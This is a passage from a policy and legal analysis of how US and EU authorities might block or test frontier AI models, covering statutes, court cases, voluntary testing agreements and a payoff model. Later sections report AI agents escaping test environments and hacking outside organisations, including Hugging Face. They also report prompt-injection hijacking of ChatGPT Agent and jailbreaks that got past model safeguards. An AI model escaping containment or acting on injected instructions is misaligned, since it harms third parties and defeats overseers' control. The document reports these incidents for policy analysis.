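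A ban on release could fall under any of Jackson's categories. If Osprey's buyers are foreign, the president can cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). If they are all American, his authority is in the twilight zone at best. Larkfield would argue that the president was acting against Congress, which restricted his control over civilian markets when it wrote the DPA. He could fall back on his general duty to defend the country, but Truman lost with that argument even while American troops were fighting in Korea.

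### How far an old statute can stretch

The argument would mostly be about what Congress had authorised. Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it to them. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the words "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country away from coal power. A year later it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not let the Education Secretary cancel $430 billion of debt.

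The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put tariffs on imports from all of America's trading partners. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the act. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

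The six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. A Lawfare article predicts that lawyers will need years to work out what the decision means.

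The ruling threatens a release ban under IEEPA less than its result suggests. The act lists nine things a president may do to a foreign transaction, including "prohibit" it. The majority treated tariffs as different in kind because they raise revenue, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose a total embargo. An order forbidding Larkfield to sell Osprey to a Chinese bank would therefore use a power that Congress listed in the act.

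The decision is much worse for a ban that relies on a general phrase, such as the DPA's power to "allocate" services. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Similarly, no president is known to have used the DPA's allocation power in its 76 years simply to keep a product from willing buyers. Roberts also refused to relax the doctrine for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

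In his dissent, Kavanaugh draws four questions from the earlier cases: whether officials are using an old law on a new problem, whether their predecessors read it the same way, whether the subject belongs to the agency's normal work, and whether the power depends on an obscure phrase. A DPA ban would do badly on at least the first two. An export control on Osprey would do better, since BIS exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. It would be weakest on the second question, because BIS had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export.

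An export control is also more likely than a domestic ban to survive a vote of the justices. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. Roberts's group rejected that exception for tariffs but left open whether it covers other foreign-affairs powers, and Kagan's group has criticised the doctrine for years. There may therefore be no majority for using it against an export control. A ban on sales between Americans has little to do with foreign affairs, so Kavanaugh's group could join Roberts's, giving six votes for applying the doctrine.

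The government could reply that refusing one model is not a major question. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a general approval scheme for AI would be one, since private investment in the field passed $100 billion in 2024. Delaying Osprey by 53 days would cost Larkfield only about $212 million in foreign revenue, far less than the nearly $50 billion at stake when the Court blocked a pandemic ban on evictions. But judges may consider the full power officials claim as well as this single use of it, and if BIS can refuse Osprey, it can refuse any model.

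*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would also help Larkfield. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. An agency can still persuade them, and its reading counts for more if it is carefully reasoned and consistent over time. BIS would have to explain why access to a model on an American server now counts as an export.

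### Does Congress have to act first?

Mark and Scher conclude that officials cannot restrict the publication of weights, or access to a model on its developer's servers, without an "explicit and unambiguous grant of authority" from Congress. They find that no agency now has that authority. Aviation and drug regulators, for example, can control AI in aircraft or medical devices, but not how capable a model may be. They think Congress would have to make clear that such measures were within the agency's job, but would not have to list every measure.

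The strongest argument for upholding such an order is that Congress has already granted power over anything that reaches foreigners, and deliberately made that power broad because it could not know which technologies would become dangerous. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires officials to identify and control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can take over a bank's network fits that description fairly easily. The Supreme Court has also accepted general wording before, in 2022, when it upheld a Covid vaccine requirement for millions of health workers under a power to set safety conditions in hospitals, although the statute did not specifically mention vaccines.

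Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers may allow restrictions in a true emergency, and they mention export law only in passing. Nine months after they wrote, Howard Lutnick sent a letter that used export law to take Fable 5 offline. No court tested the letter, but Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible. Mark and Scher's thesis seems right about a general licensing scheme and sales between Americans. It also holds for open weights as long as the export regulations exempt published software, but it is too broad when applied to foreign access to a hosted model.

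### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and Larkfield could argue that Osprey is speech. The argument comes from two cases in the 1990s, when the government treated posting encryption software online as an export that needed a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. Source code is the form of a program that programmers read and write. A federal judge held in 1996 that it is speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed, and ruled by two votes to one that requiring a licence to export such code was unconstitutional. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never happened. Judges may therefore find *Bernstein* persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

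Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. In his case, another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, calling it "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The court added that judges must consider what the code can do, and sent the case back without deciding whether the licence rule was lawful.

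Courts would treat the parts of an AI model differently. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss just as Bernstein's colleagues discussed Snuffle. They doubt that courts would protect weights, which they compare to object code, the version of a program that only a machine can use. They say the appeals panel refused to protect object code, but the panel left the question open. The comparison still seems sound, because nobody could explain Osprey by reading out its weights the way Bernstein could teach a class by showing his code on a screen.

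Osprey's answers have a better claim to protection as speech, because they are mostly ordinary language. Mark and Scher think courts would treat them as the speech of the person using the model, much as they treat a pamphlet as the speech of its author, not of the printing press. The customers could also sue. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that people had a right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and struck down a law that made them send the post office a written request before it would deliver it.

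If Osprey counts as speech, the timing of the refusal is a problem because courts presume that prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government had a rare success in 1979, when a judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

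The government would struggle to justify a ban on publishing a model's weights under Stewart's test, because the damage would depend on what strangers later did with them. Courts treat licensing somewhat more leniently. For example, they have allowed officials to review films in advance if the officials had to decide quickly and justify any refusal before a judge. Courts also expect a licensing law to contain clear standards. Lutnick's letter met none of these conditions. The order that refused Osprey has a written test and deadlines, but it sends appeals to a committee of officials, so it would also need a quick route to a court.

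### The government's best reply

The government would answer that it is regulating what Osprey does, not what anyone says. BIS refused the model because it could break into a bank, and a working exploit opens a server whether or not anybody reads it. When a rule targets function, judges apply a much easier test, which is roughly whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting far more speech than it needs to.

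Courts have accepted this reply before. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech. In 2008 an engineer who had exported software for simulating a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges.

It works less well for a model that is dangerous because of what it can explain. If BIS refused a model because it could teach someone to grow a pathogen, officials would be judging the content of its answers, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was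 coming. But that ban applied only to help given to particular groups, while refusing Osprey would keep the model from everyone.

In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to issue executive orders against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps, but federal judges blocked the resulting bans before they took effect. The WeChat judge saw serious free-speech problems, and two judges in TikTok cases relied on IEEPA's exemptions for personal communications or informational materials. Congress then passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The justices gave weight to the government's judgement about national security, but they were reviewing a statute rather than an executive order.

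A chatbot's answers look much like informational materials, so Larkfield could use the TikTok cases against an order that relied on IEEPA. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over Lutnick's letter, also raised IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Its argument had a weakness because Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no such exemption, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

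### Hearings and equal treatment

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Larkfield would first have to show that it had a property interest at stake. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that a university need not give a hearing to a professor whose one-year contract had run out, because hoping to stay did not entitle him to the job. A developer waiting for its first approval is in much the same position.

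Once BIS had approved Osprey and customers had paid for it, Larkfield would have a stronger claim. In 1971 the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault. But in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908 the Court accepted that Chicago could seize food it believed to be rotten and let the owner sue later.

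On that basis, a court would probably uphold BIS's power to suspend Osprey at once, with a hearing within seven days. Lutnick's letter is harder to defend because it gave Anthropic no hearing.

Anthropic might also have complained that officials singled it out. In a case from 2000, an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. But the government wins such a case if it had any rational reason for the different treatment, and the belief that Mythos was more capable than its rivals would probably be enough. A developer would have a stronger case if it could prove that officials were punishing it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found in the supply-chain case.

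### What judges may review under ECRA

Before an agency can make a binding rule, it normally has to submit a draft for White House review, take public comments, and then go through a second White House review. By Mark and Scher's count, each review can take 90 days and the comment period lasts 30 to 60, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting. Sending a questionnaire to ten or more companies also requires approval from the White House budget office, which can take over six months. Agencies may skip public comment for rules on military or foreign affairs, or for "good cause" such as an emergency, but judges read the good-cause exception narrowly. In 2022 a federal judge struck down the mask rule for planes and trains partly because health officials had misused that exception.

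A company can also ask a court to cancel a decision as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored important evidence. ECRA rules out most such challenges because Congress exempted decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) rules on drafting and court review. Larkfield could not use the APA to argue that CAISI's tests were badly designed, or that 17 successes in 40 attempts proved too little.

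The company could still bring constitutional claims, and it could argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. The second kind of claim seldom works, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass". A company usually has to show that officials broke a clear limit in the statute, not just that their reading of it is debatable. *Loper Bright* could therefore be less help to the company, because the Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA is exempt. BIS might then keep its reading of "export" even if a judge thought another reading was better.

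Judges are also reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security, because they know less than the officials do and the government can show them secret evidence that the company never sees. But Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because its own record contained so little evidence that Anthropic was a threat.

### The safest and most exposed measures

The table ranks the measures from safest to most exposed.

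| Measure | Best legal basis | Most serious challenge | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from developers | DPA, section 705 | The questions go beyond what defence needs | High |
| Blocking named foreign customers | IEEPA or ECRA | IEEPA's exemption for information | Fairly high |
| Testing as a condition of federal contracts | Procurement Act | Too little connection with efficient purchasing | Fairly high |
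| Compulsory testing of all frontier models | DPA, section 705 | No statute mentions new tests | Uncertain |
| A licence for all foreign access to a hosted model | ECRA | Remote access may not be an export | Uncertain |
| Approval before weights are published | ECRA, after a change to its regulations | Prior restraint | Low |
| A ban on sales between Americans | DPA, Title I | Major questions doctrine | Very low |

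An order near the bottom of the table could still work for a while, because the developer might not sue. Anthropic, for example, did not challenge Lutnick's letter. When Legion filed its case, Anthropic pointed reporters to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

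*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion argued the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" and that it failed under the major questions doctrine. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop. They can make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to happen again to the same company, but no court seems to have ruled on Legion's arguments.

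A developer that ignores an order while suing to overturn it takes a large risk. If BIS treated access by each of 1,000 foreign users as a separate violation and imposed the basic maximum fine every time, the fines would total about $374 million, and executives could face prison. Obeying the order while suing is safer, but the lawsuit can be slow. The tariff case took about a year, and importers paid more than $200 billion in the meantime, according to The Regulatory Review. A judge can suspend an order much sooner, as Lin did about three weeks after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but Anthropic got Fable 5 back by negotiation in roughly the same time.

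A suit would also have put Anthropic in court against the department that decided its licence. It had accepted a similar fight with the Pentagon, where settling would have meant giving up its limits on military use. In June, settling required a new filter and a list of promises.

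## How does a binding order compare with voluntary model sharing?

The leading American developers have let government testers examine their models since 2024, although no law requires it. Under voluntary sharing, a company decides whether to hand over a model, for how long, and what to do about the results. A binding order would require companies to take part and could also let the government block a release. How much those powers would add depends on how companies have behaved without them.

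### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to test new models before release with outside help, protect unreleased weights from theft, and share information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following summer. The promises about testing applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market.

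No company promised to give the government a model or to wait for its opinion, and the White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept the promises they did make. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI got 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and most companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing it, so the true record is probably better than the scores, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

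At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's new AI institute anything close to pre-release access.

### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to give the US government regular access to their models. They signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which announced them in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

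NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that testers can examine a model before and after release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure the capabilities an attacker would have after getting past the filters. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when it was published, including some of leading unreleased models.

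The announcement sets no minimum period of access and does not require developers to act on the results. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, was not among the five companies.

### What the tests changed

The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that the American institute tried got past the model's built-in safeguards. The institutes published their findings in November, about four weeks after the release. Neither they nor Anthropic mentioned any delay to the release.

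Testers have had more effect when they found something a developer could fix. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine these flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, then take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

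Developers want to hear about flaws like these because customers would otherwise suffer from them, but they have much less reason to welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to sell. No company has said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of what CAISI found. Officials had access to Fable 5 before its launch and, according to Anthropic, raised no objection. They then demanded its withdrawal three days after it went on sale.

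Voluntary testing may have stopped more releases than the public record shows. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but he doesn't name them or say whether their developers could have refused. Even if he is right, outsiders can't judge whether the testing stopped the right models.

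### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several companies had admitted that their models broke into outside systems during tests. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

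*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and make sure the models don't accidentally hack into anything. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

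None of these layers gives the government a model to test or lets anyone outside the company stop a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation only if somebody found out, and the auditors report to the company's own board.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations. Basu also noted a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If that report is accurate, the effectiveness of an internal team like the one the accord describes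 depends on whether executives are willing to listen to it. Nine weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported, but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

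| Arrangement | Companies | Who tests the models | Some of those missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | The company, and outsiders it chooses | xAI |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | 5 | Government evaluators | Meta, Amazon |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | The company and an independent auditor | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Google, Meta |

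Only OpenAI and Anthropic joined all four. Google and Meta each skipped at least one, and the Chinese developers of the strongest open models have no agreement with CAISI.

### A request to pause research

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private, shows what the government can get by asking. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google voluntarily told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help break encryption. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

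The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency had disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

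The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

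The companies did not announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interpreted this argument as resistance to limits on American labs. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had stopped. Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards on 30 November, weeks after the reported request. The publication is weak evidence of defiance, because the company may have finished the work earlier and says it is unrelated to the secret findings.

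The government got an early warning, secrecy and a say in the timing of the announcement. The companies had their own reasons to agree to all three, since none would want to be blamed for breaking online banking. The pause would have set them back, and there is no public sign that the government got it. The government may have had little choice but to ask, because none of the statutes that could support an order clearly lets officials stop an American company from doing mathematics on its own computers.

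### What companies give more readily when they are free to refuse

The best argument for voluntary sharing is that testers learn more than they would under a binding order. The Defense Production Act is a doubtful basis for making a company run new tests, let alone build a version of its model without safeguards. Companies often give CAISI such versions voluntarily when it asks.

If the same evaluators could use their results to block a sale, the developer's lawyers would check every answer, and its engineers might avoid running a test whose result they would have to report. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, because they would be less frank with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA still licenses pilots and aircraft. Candid reporting and binding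 rules can coexist if different people handle them, which is also why Thomas's plan separates a new regulator from NIST.

Voluntary agreements are also quicker to make. CAISI could sign one as soon as a company was willing, whereas the rule for Biden's compulsory reports was still a draft when he left office. A developer has no reason to sue over terms it agreed to, and the two sides can change the tests when a new kind of danger appears.

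Voluntary sharing depends on trust, which can be fragile. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director of CAISI for four days before officials pushed him out, according to Axios. A company that shares its most dangerous model with CAISI cannot be sure who will run the office next month.

Industry's main complaint about binding review is the delay. Companies argued for a 14-day limit when the White House proposed 90 days, and OpenAI warned in June that government control of its customer list kept useful tools from defenders. Sacks adds that compulsory audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that small developers cannot, so he calls Amodei's proposals for binding rules "regulatory capture". His objection is a good one against an order that would cover every company adapting a small model for its own business, but much weaker against one that covers only the handful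 of developers whose models pass a high threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, but licensing the developer would be a poor way to control those.

### What a volunteer can withhold

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, wants the government to have the power to block releases. It has already tried a voluntary approach. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading lab announced a pause, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

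A power to block matters most in the rare case where a test goes badly and the developer disagrees. Without that power, CAISI can only try to persuade the company. A voluntary programme can also miss developers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies take part in the voluntary programme set up under the June order. Without a list of participants, the public can't tell whether the programme misses one unimportant company or the developer of the next Mythos.

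Some restraint has been purely voluntary. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest cyber functions to trusted testers at first. This would cost OpenAI little, because most customers were not buying Astra to break into networks. Holding back a whole model while a rival sells a similar one costs a company much more.

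### Two companies and a 30-day wait

Suppose Larkfield and an invented rival, Brightmoor, each have a new model ready on the same day, and CAISI asks both to wait 30 days while it finishes testing. The customers choosing a supplier that month are worth $200 million. If both launch without waiting, they get $100 million each. If only one launches, it gets $160 million and the other gets $40 million. If both wait, a few customers lose interest and each gets $90 million.

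Suppose each untested launch also has a one-in-ten chance of causing an attack so serious that customers lose faith in the whole industry, which would cost each company $300 million. An untested launch by either company then costs each of them $30 million on average. The table shows each company's expected payoff, in millions of dollars.

| | Brightmoor waits | Brightmoor launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
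| Larkfield waits | Larkfield 90, Brightmoor 90 | Larkfield 10, Brightmoor 130 |
| Larkfield launches | Larkfield 130, Brightmoor 10 | Larkfield 40, Brightmoor 40 |

Larkfield does better by launching whatever Brightmoor does. It gets 130 instead of 90 if Brightmoor waits, and 40 instead of 10 if Brightmoor launches. Brightmoor faces the same choice, so both launch and get 40, although each would have got 90 if both had waited. Doubt about each other is enough to cause this, even if neither company is greedy or careless.

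A voluntary delay can still hold if the companies expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose that after either company breaks the agreement, neither ever waits again. Breaking it gains a company $40 million now and loses it $50 million in every later round. Keeping the agreement is therefore more profitable as long as the chance of another round is always at least 44%. A chance that high seems likely while developers release new models every few months, but less likely if a company thinks the next model will put it permanently ahead. The agreement also fails if companies can break it without anyone noticing.

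A delay is easiest when a company has no close rival. If Larkfield were the only seller, launching at once would bring $200 million minus the $30 million risk, or $170 million, while waiting would bring $180 million, so it would wait without being asked. Anthropic was in a similar position when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic gave security reasons, which there is no need to doubt, but its lead made acting on them much cheaper.

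A binding order changes the result by adding a penalty. If the penalty for launching early cost a company more than $40 million, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The company would consider its chance of escaping punishment, so if officials punished only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. But the order would not bind a third developer in another country, which could still take customers from both companies and expose the public to an untested model.

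Recent promises about training and research follow the same pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

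Amodei also suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. For now, Anthropic will do this alone for 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said this period was so short that it nearly left him speechless. The gap is roughly what we would expect from the payoff table, because a company that would accept a long wait if everyone had to can accept only a short one by itself. Amodei drew the same conclusion about rules in general, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

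Sacks would say that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. That could be one of its motives, but a company trying only to burden others would be unlikely to delay its own training first. Lifland objects to a purely domestic delay because he thinks making the most advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, and China would catch up well before that work was finished. China's developers correspond to the third company in the example.

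### How voluntary is it?

The payoff table assumes that a company can refuse CAISI's request without being punished, but no developer has been able to count on that since June 2026. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline after Anthropic declined to withdraw it, and two weeks later OpenAI let the government approve each early customer for GPT-5.6. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption problem.

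Some refusals have brought no penalty. Meta had no agreement with CAISI in May and does not seem to have suffered for it. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly argued against slowing cryptography research, and the White House reposted their statement on X. The pressure seems to depend on how worried officials are about a particular model and how well they get on with its developer. Companies may find this harder to plan for than a fixed rule.

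The courts have sometimes treated official requests as commands. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. It could not ban a book, but it reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this was unconstitutional censorship. In 2024 it unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly offered to treat insurers leniently if they dropped gun groups as customers.

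These cases protect speech, so a developer would have to persuade a judge that its model counts as speech. It would also have to be willing to sue the officials who test its products. Customers who lost access would have trouble suing in its place. In another case from 2024, the court ruled that people whose posts had been removed by social media companies couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown that pressure from officials had caused the removals.

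For this reason, a company could be freer under a published binding order than under a voluntary system backed by threats. When BIS refused Osprey in the earlier example, Larkfield got a test score, written reasons and an appeal. A developer that gives in to a threatening phone call from an official gets none of these, and its competitors never learn what standard officials applied.

Punishing a company for refusing can also deprive the government of the access it wants. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its contract terms, and by 23 June, during that dispute, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Three weeks earlier, Trump had made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough to review.

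## What can legislation do that an executive order cannot?

Congress could pass a law allowing a president to stop Larkfield from selling Osprey to Americans, a power the president would struggle to find in existing statutes. Congress could also fund the testers and set the fines, which a president cannot do by executive order. The European Union already has a law that lets officials take a model off the market, and Chinese officials approve chatbots before the public may use them. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier models, while the main federal bills are pending in Congress.

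### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024. The rules for developers of these models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

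The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the rules apply to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

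*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three main powers of the AI Office, a part of the Commission, as steps. The office can first demand documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Anthropic's published promises after the Fable 5 shutdown were not legally binding.

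The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

The Act does not require approval before release, so if Larkfield had done its risk assessment, it could put Osprey on sale in Germany and the AI Office would have to respond afterward. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call technical discussions with developers their "first tool of choice" and reserve the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. The office also has few staff. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 for this work by 2030.

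### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

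Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its breach, whereas Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

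It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but that phrase normally means a planned trial, and neither company had planned to attack anyone.

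The Commission's better argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe than if nobody outside the company had ever used it. If the companies' reading prevails, European law will have much the same gap as an American order that controls only deployment.

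### China's clearance before launch

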